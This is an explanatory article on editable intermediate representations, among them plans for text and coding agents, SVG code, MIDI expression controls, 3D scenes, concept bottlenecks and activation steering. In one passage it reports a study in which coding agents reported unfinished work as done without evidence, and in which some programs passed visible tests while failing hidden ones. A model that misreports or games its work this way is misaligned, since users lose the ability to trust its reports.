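Bamberger and colleagues say that following the plan strictly can make text sound stilted, and that looser writing is more fluent. They report how much less closely the looser modes follow the plan but give no fluency score, so the size of any gain in fluency is unclear. Their comparison also covers only one topic.

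For subtopics, the wording of the plan mattered much more than the writing mode. When Bamberger and colleagues replaced subtopics specific to plastic pollution with general ones such as "ethical principles", coverage of the planned subtopics under strict writing fell from 93.5% to 52.4%. Only 2.7% of the steps meant to discuss "justice and fairness" passed. Vague subtopics are harder for the judge to recognise as well as for the writer to follow, so the real drop may be smaller. Still, someone editing an outline will probably steer the text better with "recycling plants can't process mixed plastic" than with "practical problems".

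Plans also affected how persuasive the arguments were. Bamberger and colleagues used their earlier results to predict which untried plans would work well, and made the system follow the 50 most promising. The new arguments won 78.7% of the judge's comparisons in strict mode and 81.0% in restructured mode, against arguments of similar length from randomly chosen plans. A better plan can therefore improve a text even when the model rewrites it freely. The judge's choices are a reasonable guide here, since they matched those of the majority of human readers on 72% of a sample of pairs.

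### Plans for coding and research agents

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. A misunderstanding at the start can waste all that work, so several products let the user correct a plan first. GitHub's Copilot Workspace, previewed in 2024, drafted a specification and then a list of files to change, and users could edit both. Amazon's Kiro, from 2025, turns a request into separate files for requirements, design and tasks. Research agents can also let users correct a plan before the search starts. When Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini assistant in December 2024, the agent proposed a research plan for the user to revise or approve.

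A specification describes what the finished program must do, such as "Visitors can cancel a booking up to 24 hours ahead." A plan lists the steps for building it, such as "Add a cancel button to the bookings page." Changing 24 hours to 48 changes what counts as a correct program, but reordering the steps may not change the result.

In HULA, a system that works inside the issue tracker Jira, one model finds the relevant files and drafts a coding plan, a software engineer reviews it, and a second model writes the code. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports a trial on 663 real issues in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. They merged 56 of the resulting code changes into their software, or about one for every 12 issues. Engineers may have had many reasons not to merge a change, but an approved plan doesn't guarantee code that people will use. The figures also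 don't show how HULA would have done without the review.

Coding agents can fail to fully implement even a clear specification. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build and modify other AI agents from written requirements, and none came close to meeting every requirement. Some programs passed the visible test cases but failed others, and some had code that looked complete but did little when it ran. Agents also reported work as finished without evidence. A user who has edited a specification therefore still needs to test the program against it, preferably on cases the agent hasn't seen.

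*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how plans affect finished code. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, tried to fix real bugs using four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers varied this plan by removing, adding, reordering or repeating parts.

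To measure whether an agent followed its plan, they combined three scores:

$$\mathrm{PC} = (C \cdot O \cdot F)^{1/3}$$

$C$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. $O$ is the largest number of phases that the agent first reached in the planned order, as a share of all planned phases. $F$ falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work not in the plan. An agent that writes its test before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise follows the standard plan, has $C = 1$, $O = 3/4$ and $F = 1$, so its plan compliance is about 0.91. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to patching it scores about 0.63.

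All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, though two of them only slightly fewer. Removing a single phase could be more harmful than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse without the validation phase because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught. The largest losses are harder to interpret. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands on 349 of the 497 bugs in the main benchmark, so this small change to the plan disrupted its basic operation as well as its approach to the bugs.

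The agents also didn't always follow the revised plans. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small sometimes wrote reproducing tests even when Liu and colleagues had removed that phase from the plan. When the new plan put the patch before the reproducing test, Devstral-small kept to the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. But after Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation between runs, the reordering made almost no difference to the success rate (38.3% before, 38% after).

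The models fixed a few bugs only when they had no plan. Often, the standard plan had led them to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then keep revising the patch to pass that test. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

Researchers changed these general plans for every bug at once, whereas a user would normally edit a plan for one particular task. The four models were also already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared. The experiment still shows why editing a plan affects an agent less predictably than editing a layout affects BBQ's renderer, which is a strict bottleneck. A coding agent chooses each action from everything in its context, where the plan is one influence among a growing collection of files, error messages and earlier reasoning.

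When Liu and colleagues put the standard plan back into the context every five steps, success rates improved with all four models. Such reminders are easier if the plan is kept outside the model's context. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system that stores a project's shared state in the team's existing collaboration tools, so that an agent can recover its place without relying on the model's memory. An agent that rereads an editable plan from a file in the same way can also pick up changes the user makes after the work has started.

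## What changes when the representation is a program, a musical score or a 3D scene?

When the representation is a program that ordinary software executes, the same program gives the same output every time, and the rules of the language define in advance what each edit does. Coding agents and BBQ's renderer are neural networks that interpret what they receive, so an agent can skip a step of its plan, and the renderer can draw a dog slightly outside its box.

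A language model writes a program in a language with precisely defined operations, and the computer runs it to produce the picture, animation or object. Stanford's lecture describes this as an increasingly common way to generate visual content. Only the rendering is exact, because the language model is still a neural network and may write different programs for the same request.

### Moving one coordinate in a vector drawing

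SVG files are the simplest example. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VectorGym*, treat them as programs because the code spells out a drawing's shapes and styles and translates directly into what appears on screen. This is a crude version of the park poster, on a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 units:

```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 1000 1000">
  <rect width="1000" height="1000" fill="#7FB069"/>
  <rect x="120" y="300" width="220" height="620" fill="#B22234"/>
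  <rect x="360" y="640" width="180" height="260" fill="#96693C"/>
  <text x="200" y="140" font-size="70" fill="white">Sunday in the Park</text>
</svg>
```

The three rectangles are the grass, the woman and the dog. To move the dog, the user changes `x="360"` to `x="740"`. At one pixel per unit, 46,800 pixels turn from brown to green, another 46,800 turn from green to brown, and the other 906,400 don't change. The dog's colour exactly matches the RGB value in the file, whereas BBQ's colours were visibly off on average. The edit also requires no guess about what was behind the dog, because the program draws the whole lawn before the dog.

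In the earlier notation, $y = g(z, x, \varepsilon)$ becomes $y = g(z)$, a strict bottleneck without noise. Anyone who knows the language can work out what an edit will change without running an experiment. (Two programs may still draw the title in different fonts or smooth the edges differently.)

Exact execution also preserves things that ought to change. If the poster had a separate dark ellipse for the dog's shadow, moving the dog would leave the shadow behind unless the planner had grouped the two shapes. A good neural renderer would usually redraw the shadow without a separate edit.

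These guarantees cover edits that the user makes directly in the code. Many people would rather type "move the dog to the right", which leaves a language model to find the correct line and choose the number. *Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) tested this with 40 damaged SVG drawings, with about five faults each. The instructions described the faults in everyday words, such as a railway station signal that had gone dark. Because the drawings were code, ordinary software could check every repair and every element that should not have changed.

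The best of 34 models, Claude Sonnet 5, fully succeeded on 15% of the drawings. Length limits cut off 40% of its answers, so the score understates what it can do. But HY 3 returned a valid file every time and still succeeded on only 7.5%. In the valid files, the models changed only 2.4% of the objects that should have stayed the same. Far more often, they left repairs unfinished or returned unusable files.

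An exact renderer makes it easier to train a better planner. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the programs that their model wrote and rewarded the model according to how similar the resulting pictures were to the intended ones. The eight-billion-parameter model's overall score on drawing, editing and describing SVG files rose from 58.7 to 66.1 out of 100.

### The three levels of MIDI-DDSP

A musical score fixes less than an SVG file does. It gives the notes, but the player decides how much vibrato to use or when a long note should swell. MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, leaves most of this open too. Wu, Manilow and colleagues (2021), in *MIDI-DDSP*, divided the path from notes to sound into three levels, each of which a user can edit:

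- *Notes*: the pitch, start and end of each note.
- *Expression controls*: six numbers between 0 and 1 for each note, such as its volume and vibrato.
- *Synthesis parameters*: 127 numbers for every four milliseconds of sound.

The synthesis parameters drive a formula from *differentiable digital signal processing*, or DDSP, which adds up 60 sine waves and some noise:

$$y(t) = a(t)\sum_{k=1}^{60} h_k(t)\,\sin\!\left(2\pi k\int_0^t f_0(\tau)\,d\tau\right) + n(t)$$

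Here $f_0$ is the pitch in hertz, $a$ is the overall strength of the tone, and $h_k$ is the share that goes to the $k$-th harmonic. The term $n$ is filtered noise, such as the scrape of a bow. A fixed reverb follows. Edits at this level have exact effects. For example, doubling $f_0$ raises the note by an octave without changing the balance of the harmonics.

Few users would want to write almost 32,000 numbers for each second of music, so neural networks fill in whatever the user leaves out. One network predicts the expression controls from the notes, and others predict the synthesis parameters from both. An edit to the vibrato control therefore passes through a network that determines how the pitch curve changes. The network also samples that curve at random, so the same settings can produce slightly different performances.

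To test how well the networks follow the expression controls, Wu and colleagues moved each control from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the same property in the resulting synthesis parameters. The table gives the correlation between the control setting and the measured value, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Control | What it sets | All 13 instruments | Violin | Tuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
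| Volume | average loudness | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Volume fluctuation | how much the loudness varies | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Volume peak position | when the note is loudest | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Vibrato | how far the pitch wavers | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | strength of the high harmonics | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Attack noise | noise as the note starts | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The tuba's vibrato control barely works. Its control over the volume peak is similarly weak, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be due to the instrument itself or to too few examples of the technique in the training recordings. A formula doesn't have such gaps, because the meaning of its inputs isn't learned from examples.

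In a listening test, 14 people heard pairs of short clips and chose the one that sounded more like a person playing a real violin. They compared each pair of systems 64 times. They chose MIDI-DDSP over the sampled strings in Ableton, a professional music program, by 59 to 5, although nobody had adjusted Ableton's expression by hand, so every note had the same vibrato. They chose real recordings over MIDI-DDSP by 44 to 20.

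When the synthesis parameters came from a real recording instead of the networks' predictions, the formula's output beat the real recordings 35 to 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The formula could therefore produce a convincing violin sound, and most of MIDI-DDSP's loss of realism came from predicting the performance.

### Learned renderers for guitar and violin

Recent systems keep the editable curves but replace the formula with a generative model. *Expressive Guitar Synthesis via Controllable Latent Flow Matching* (Fu, Yeh and Yang, 2026) predicts a pitch curve and a loudness curve for each of a guitar's six strings. The user can redraw the curves before a flow-matching network, like BBQ's renderer, turns them into sound.

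Thirty-two listeners gave this system an average of 3.04 out of 5 for overall preference, compared with 2.62 for DDSP-Guitar, an earlier system built on DDSP, and 3.91 for real recordings. A version without the predicted curves scored 2.54, so the editable stage seems to have improved the sound as well.

This approach loses precision. When Fu and colleagues gave the network the true curves from real recordings, the pitch of its output was still off by about 15 cents on average (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone). Some of this may be the pitch tracker's error, but sine waves driven by the same curve would be in tune by construction. The network also receives each note's start time directly from the MIDI file, to help it where the predicted curves are unreliable. A user who delays a note in the curves but not in the MIDI file therefore gives the network two different start times.

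Professional composers mostly use a third method, which plays back recordings of individual notes. This lets a fixed procedure produce a realistic timbre without a formula for it, but someone has to record every technique, and users have to program each change of technique in detail. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial violin of this kind with VIOLET, a diffusion model that takes notes, a playing technique for each note, and a loudness curve. The commercial violin followed the requested loudness slightly better, with a correlation of 0.671 against 0.631. In short excerpts with one technique each, 15 expert listeners also preferred its sound quality. In longer passages that mixed techniques, its lead was not statistically significant. VIOLET learned largely from audio produced by the same commercial violin, which may have limited how far the model could improve on that violin.

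### Adobe's 3D scratchpad

A 3D scene can store details that a flat layout has no field for, such as the direction the dog is facing, which the user can change by editing a number. Perspective is also exact. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ from the camera appears with height $fH/Z$, where $f$ depends on the lens, so moving the dog twice as far away halves its height in the picture.

Saha, Krs and colleagues (2026), in *3D Space as a Scratchpad for Editable Text-to-Image Generation*, use such a scene as a draft for an ordinary image. In this system, which the Adobe team published at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, language-model agents take a prompt through four steps:

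1. One agent lists the subjects. An image generator then draws each one separately, and another model turns each drawing into a 3D mesh.
2. A second agent places the meshes in an empty scene.
3. A third corrects their direction, position and size.
4. A fourth chooses among five camera views.

A geometry engine then measures how far each visible point is from the camera. A neural network renders the final image from this depth map, the drawings of the subjects and an expanded prompt. The engine computes the dog's outline exactly, but the network generates the fur and lighting and may not follow that outline exactly.

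Saha and colleagues tested how well the images matched 870 difficult prompts from GenAI-Bench and 540 from CompoundPrompts, such as those involving counting or negation. They asked a vision model whether each image matched its prompt and recorded the probability the model assigned to "Yes".

| System | How it plans | GenAI-Bench | CompoundPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | no planning | 0.63 | 0.85 |
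| RPG with FLUX.1 | regions of a flat image | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Idea2Img | repeated rewriting of the prompt | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3D scratchpad | 3D scene | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Saha and colleagues report a headline improvement of 32% over FLUX.1 used without any planning. Idea2Img achieved most of that gain without geometry, by generating images, criticising them and rewriting the prompt over three rounds. Limited to one round, it scored 0.75. The third and fourth agents together added less than 0.01, although few prompts depended on direction or camera angle.

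The better argument for the 3D scene is that people can edit it, which they can't do with a prompt rewritten by Idea2Img. Users can move, turn or resize a mesh by hand or with a written instruction. The software then erases the subject from the old picture, fills the gap and draws the subject in its new place, with a margin around it for shadows. The paper gives examples of these edits but doesn't measure how often they succeed. It also notes that the agents tend to arrange subjects too evenly and can't bend the subjects' joints, so the poster's dog could be turned to face the woman but not made to sit.

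### A floor plan that goes back through the model

Architects already work with exact vector drawings in computer-aided design (CAD) software. *PlanCraft* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets them start from a partial sketch of a home. A diffusion model completes the floor plan as a small image, and fixed rules convert the image into polygons for the rooms. The software then builds 3D walls from the polygons. A language model proposes rules for the furniture, and a solver uses these rules to place the furniture without collisions.

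An architect can export the plan as CAD vectors, move a wall by hand, and feed the drawing back in. The system then turns the vectors back into an image, which guides the diffusion model in generating a new plan. The wall may therefore end up somewhere other than where the architect put it, and other walls may move too. The model works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, so in a plan 16 metres wide, each pixel covers 25 centimetres and a ten-centimetre correction could easily disappear. Building the 3D walls directly from the edited vectors would avoid both problems, but the software would no longer adapt the other rooms to the change.

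PlanCraft's floor plans have an FID of 4.03, against 10.35 for HouseDiffusion, the best earlier system in the comparison. But PlanCraft generates 12 candidates for each request and discards any that fall into disconnected pieces, and without this filter its FID is 11.67, slightly worse than HouseDiffusion's. Even unfiltered, its plans overlap more with the real ones (an IoU of 0.498 against 0.412), though PlanCraft is given the approximate position of each room, while HouseDiffusion is given only a graph of how the rooms connect.

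Zeng and colleagues also asked 26 people with architectural training to use PlanCraft and Holodeck, a 2024 system in which language models design the floor plan themselves. They rated PlanCraft's homes 15 points higher than Holodeck's, out of 100, for rational layout. This supports settling the floor plan before adding furniture. None of the experiments tested what happens to a plan after an architect edits it.

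### When the language has no term for something

The brown rectangle in the SVG poster is exactly where the file puts it, but it doesn't look like a terrier. A planner could add hundreds of curves for the fur, but the file would then be much harder to edit by hand. Stanford's lecture includes the question of what language would suit a request to make a cat's tail curve back into a photograph. A program needs clearly defined steps, and it is hard to see what those would be for a tail the camera never captured.

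Designers of such systems can leave these details out or have a neural renderer fill them in. Computer graphics researchers increasingly use neural renderers. A conventional engine produces *G-buffers*, images that record properties such as depth, surface direction and base colour at every pixel, and a neural network turns them into a realistic picture. The fewer properties the engine supplies, the more the network has to fill in. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), supplying only depth or only edges often produced objects of the wrong kind, overly smooth surfaces and unrealistic shadows. A full set of buffers worked better.

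Even detailed buffers omit some information about a scene. The ray tracer in *TRON* (2026) doesn't compute how light scatters beneath a surface such as skin, so the neural renderer has to generate that effect itself. Networks may also fail to follow the information that the buffers do contain. *RGBX-Next* (2026) reports that some earlier models made broadly realistic pictures but didn't match their buffers closely.

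A game engine's own description of a face wasn't enough to prevent Nvidia's DLSS 5 from changing it. DLSS 5 uses a neural network to make the engine's images look more realistic, and after its announcement critics objected that it had transformed characters' faces (Golberg, *DLSS 5*, 2026). In July 2026 Nvidia responded by offering game studios a choice of three models, automatic masks and settings for individual objects. There are also two main global sliders, one of them for "Structure" (TechSpot, *Nvidia is giving developers more control over DLSS 5*, 2026). A studio can use such controls to limit the network's changes to a face.

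## Can a representation inside the network be made editable?

People can read layouts, outlines, scores and programs. The numbers passed between a neural network's layers, called *activations*, have no labels, so a user who wants the person in a generated portrait to smile can't tell which of several hundred numbers to change. Developers can train a layer so that its numbers have agreed meanings, or search a trained network for patterns that correspond to something a person would recognise.

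### Concept bottlenecks in classifiers

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer whose units stand for named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks that classify images. One of the paper's models graded arthritis severity in knee X-rays. It estimated ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, then calculated the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was only a flaw in the image could correct that one number and get a new grade.

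One way to train such a model is to add a second goal to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{grade}} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\hat{c}_j, c_j)$$

The first term penalises wrong grades. The second penalises any difference between the model's estimate $\hat{c}_j$ of a concept and the radiologist's label $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The bottleneck model's grades were at least as accurate as an ordinary network's, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. When Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing just two estimates with the true labels, the error fell to about 0.3. In a second task, naming bird species, the bottleneck model made more errors than the ordinary network, 19.9% against 17.5%.

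Corrections stopped helping when $\lambda$ was too small. At $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the X-ray model's estimates with the true labels slightly increased its error, because the units no longer represented exactly the concepts they were named after. A related problem is *concept leakage*, where a concept's unit also carries other information. The bone-spur unit can take many values, so the model might learn to output 0.71 instead of 0.74 to encode something about the cartilage. Setting the unit to 1 would then erase that information too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended? (2021)* reports that its own results depend heavily on $\lambda$.

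### From classifiers to generators

Ten facts may be enough to grade a knee, but no short list of concepts can specify a face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore placed a vector for unnamed information beside the named concepts. Their generator works in four steps:

1. The early layers produce a *latent vector*, the list of numbers from which the rest of the network will make the image.
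2. For each named concept $i$, the bottleneck computes a probability $\hat{c}_i$ and two vectors, $w_i^+$ for the concept's presence and $w_i^-$ for its absence.
3. It passes on the mixture $w_i = \hat{c}_i w_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)\, w_i^-$ for each of the $k$ concepts, together with the unnamed vector $w_{k+1}$.
4. The remaining layers decode all of these vectors into an image.

If the model gives "smiling" a probability of 0.1, the mixture is 10% presence vector and 90% absence vector. If a user sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes the presence vector alone, and the later layers generate the face again.

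The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\cos(w_i, w_{k+1})\right|$$

The task loss is the generator's usual training loss, and the concept loss compares the probabilities with human labels. The orthogonality loss discourages the unnamed vector from pointing in the same direction as any concept's vector. Without it, the unnamed vector could also encode "smiling", and the later layers would receive conflicting information after an edit. Koh and colleagues had warned that any side channel around the concepts would prevent clean edits for this reason. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same three kinds of loss to generate proteins.

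Ismail and colleagues tested how each part affects *steerability*. They took images that a separate classifier judged to lack a concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often the classifier found it in the new image. The full model succeeded 25.6% of the time on eight concepts from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Steerability fell to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the unnamed vector, and 11.0% without the concept loss. Removing the unnamed vector also made the images much worse, raising FID from about 9 to 44.1. The vector is therefore hard to do without, even though it can make edits less precise.

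With the side channel in place, the bottleneck hardly affected FID, which rose from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, and from 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model. Steering remained unreliable, with about three edits in four failing even with the bottleneck. Ismail and colleagues report up to a tenfold improvement in steerability over standard ways of conditioning a generator, but those methods almost never worked in this test. The best rival of the same type scored 9.2% on the eight concepts.

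A cosine of zero also doesn't prove that two vectors share no information. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has zero covariance with its square, even though the number completely determines the square. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a concept bottleneck to measurements of single cells, where the unnamed part has to hold everything from the donor's identity to the state of the cell. It keeps the architecture and changes only the penalty, using kernels, which can detect nonlinear relationships that covariance misses.

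### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Training a new generator around a bottleneck is expensive and needs labelled images. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) instead tried two methods that start from pretrained generators and leave their weights unchanged.

The *concept autoencoder* sits in the middle of the generator. One small network compresses the latent vector into the named concepts plus 40 unnamed numbers, and another expands these back into a latent vector for the generator to decode. Its losses train it to recover the original latent vector and image, predict the concepts correctly, and make an edited concept appear in the output.

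The *concept controller* only reads the latent vector $h$ and predicts its concepts, written $\Omega(h)$. When the user asks for a set of concepts $c^*$, the software searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the prediction match:

$$h^* = h + \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_c\big(\Omega(h+\delta),\, c^*\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ stops any single number in the latent vector from moving too far. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of faces, the two methods had very different effects on FID:

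| Setup | FID |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.66 |
| With concept autoencoder, no edit | 9.52 |
| With concept autoencoder, after an edit | 9.65 |
| Latent vector optimised towards the target concepts | about 7.66 |

Nearly all of the autoencoder's loss of fidelity occurs before anyone edits anything. It compresses every latent vector into the named concepts and 40 other numbers, which loses some detail, and the generator can't adapt because its weights are frozen. The controller makes small changes to the complete latent vector, so it doesn't have to compress the unnamed details. When a bottleneck is trained from scratch, as in Ismail and colleagues' model, the later layers learn to generate images from its output. That probably explains why FID rose by only 0.1 there, although the scores aren't comparable because those tests used 64-by-64-pixel images.

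Kulkarni and colleagues report that their methods train 4 to 15 times faster than earlier concept bottleneck generators and improve on them by about 25% on average in tests of interpretability and steerability. They acknowledge that they didn't measure changes to other attributes, so an edit meant to add a smile would have counted as a success even if it also made the person look 20 years older.

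The controller may also find a latent vector that produces the desired concept prediction without putting a visible smile on the face. Its search resembles an *adversarial attack*, in which someone looks for a tiny change that fools a classifier.

### Concept bottlenecks for molecules

Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, did check the other attributes. They applied both approaches to molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. Each concept was the presence or absence of a chemical substructure, such as a four-atom ring, which ordinary software can verify exactly.

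The bottleneck made the generated molecules resemble the reference set more closely. The Fréchet ChemNet distance, a chemical counterpart of FID, fell from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14, depending on the concepts. The share of chemically valid molecules ranged from 68.5% to 74.1%, compared with 73.8% without a bottleneck.

Editing worked less well. The table shows the results when the researchers switched on one concept that a molecule lacked. "Added" is the percentage of edits that produced the requested substructure, and "kept" is the percentage of the other concepts that stayed the same.

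| Method | 10 concepts: added | 10 concepts: kept | 35 concepts: added | 35 concepts: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional generator | 16.1 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 79.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 32.0 | 54.8 | 17.8 | 71.4 |
| Concept controller | 18.8 | 66.7 | 19.0 | 67.8 |

With ten concepts, the bottleneck doubled the success rate but preserved only 54.8% of the other concepts. The chosen concepts were each present in roughly half of the molecules, so even two unrelated molecules would agree on about half of them. By this measure, in many cases the user would have got the requested ring in an almost unrelated molecule.

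Some single edits are also impossible, such as adding a four-atom ring to a molecule that is supposed to have no rings. Balaji and colleagues therefore tried switching to the nearest combination of concepts in the training data that included the requested concept. With 35 concepts, this raised the bottleneck's success rate from 17.8% to 31.5%, above the conditional generator's 24.7%. The controller's success rate fell to 9.2%.

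The paper suggests that concept leakage is the likely reason for the mixed results, but it doesn't test this directly. The concepts the bottleneck reported also matched the finished molecule only 62% to 71% of the time, so a user would often be editing a list that was already wrong.

### Trajectory Forcing

Concept bottlenecks only allow edits to concepts that someone named before training. *Trajectory Forcing* (Kocabas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids named concepts by showing the network's intermediate results as rough pictures. The generator builds an image in four stages: the object and its background, then the object's parts, then smaller parts, and finally the full detail.

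Each stage is a grid of 16 by 16 squares, with 768 numbers for each square. The numbers come from DINOv2, a vision network that gives similar things similar features. To make training examples, Kocabas and colleagues grouped the squares of real photographs into regions and gave every square $i$ in a region $R$ the region's average features:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the original feature vector of square $j$. At the coarsest stage, a photograph of a terrier on a lawn becomes one vector for the dog and another for everything else. Clustering forms the groups automatically, so nobody has to label parts.

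The generator learns to produce each stage from the one before in one pass through the network. A single decoder can turn any stage into a preview image for the user. The user can then make two kinds of edit. A *feature edit* replaces a region's numbers with those of another region or another picture, for example to give a bird a different wing. A *shape edit* moves squares from one region to its neighbour, which might make a nose bigger. After an edit, the generator keeps the coarser stages and regenerates the finer ones.

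The stage therefore controls how far an edit spreads. Kocabas and colleagues measured the structural similarity of the unedited areas before and after each edit, where 1 means identical:

| Edit | Object or background | Part | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Shape | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The previews show less than a layout does. Kocabas and colleagues say that early previews of cluttered scenes may lose the fine structure a user needs to judge them. The method also assumes that the main object is near the centre. It uses ImageNet's category labels rather than written prompts, and the network receives the label at every stage, so if a user replaces the terrier's features with a cat's, the network is still given the label for a terrier.

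Trajectory Forcing's largest model has an FID of 5.97, while the best generator in the comparison, which also works with DINOv2 features, scores 1.13. That generator trained for ten times as many passes through the data, so the gap can't be attributed to editable stages alone. Extra training lowered Trajectory Forcing's FID to 1.98, but that training directly optimised the kind of image features that FID measures. The method also involved a trade-off, since giving more weight to clean regions during training made FID settle at a worse level.

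### Activation steering and TalkTuner

Some traits can be edited in a finished language model without adding a bottleneck. *Activation steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model is working:

$$h' = h + N v$$

The number $N$ sets the strength of the edit. To find $v$, researchers can collect texts that differ in one trait and train a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts the trait from a weighted sum of the activations. The probe's weights form the vector $v$, which points from one side of the trait towards the other.

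*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this to let people see and change what a chatbot had inferred about them. Its prototype, TalkTuner, runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. A panel beside the chat shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with its confidence in each as a percentage. The user can pin any of these, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

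In a study with 19 people, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Across all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Wrong estimates were still informative. When one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Participants wanted the control buttons, rating them 6.0 out of 7, and five volunteered that they preferred the buttons to writing a longer prompt. Most participants were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before.

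The edits often changed more than tone. When Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii said there were no direct flights. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives made the same change and got an eight-day itinerary. Nothing in the panel indicated either effect. The steering method also assumes that the model represents the four traits independently.

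### Why reading a trait differs from controlling it

TalkTuner uses different probes for reading and for control. Chen and colleagues trained the reading probe at the end of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", where the model is about to state the trait. They trained the control probe at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer. To test control, they steered the model towards opposite traits, using 30 questions per trait, and asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which user.

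| Test | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probe that read slightly worse steered better on all four traits, with 117 successes out of 120 against 105.

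Steering along a probe's direction can leave a model's answer almost unchanged, even when the probe reads the trait well. Suppose two activations both reflect a trait that is either +1 or −1. The first is noisy, with a variance of 1, but the model uses it to write its answer. The second is cleaner, with a variance of 0.1, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A probe trained to read the trait will weight the second activation ten times as heavily as the first. Steering a distance of 1 along the probe's direction therefore changes the second activation by almost 1 and the first by only about 0.1. This shifts the probe's reading but barely affects the answer. Steering along the first activation alone would change the answer, even though that activation measures the trait less accurately.

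Edits can avoid this problem if they are trained for their effect on the output. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduces REMEDI, a method for changing facts about people and places. It turns a statement such as "plays the oboe" into a vector and adds it to the model's representation of a person. Training rewards the vector only if the model's continuation fits the statement, and penalises changes to its predictions for the words between the person's name and that continuation. When the language model GPT-J had to work out people's occupations from short biographies, it ranked the right one first 55% of the time from the text alone and 71% with REMEDI. Its writing remained about as fluent, by an automatic measure.

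Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained with a concept bottleneck from the start, brings the two approaches together. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits the activations into three parts:

$$h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i + \sum_{j} u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each has a strength $k_i$ and a learned direction $K_i$. The second sum covers unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. If a user raises one concept's strength from $k_i$ to $k_i'$ and everything else stays fixed, the activations change by $(k_i' - k_i)K_i$. Activation steering uses the same arithmetic, but here the model has used that direction to predict words throughout training.

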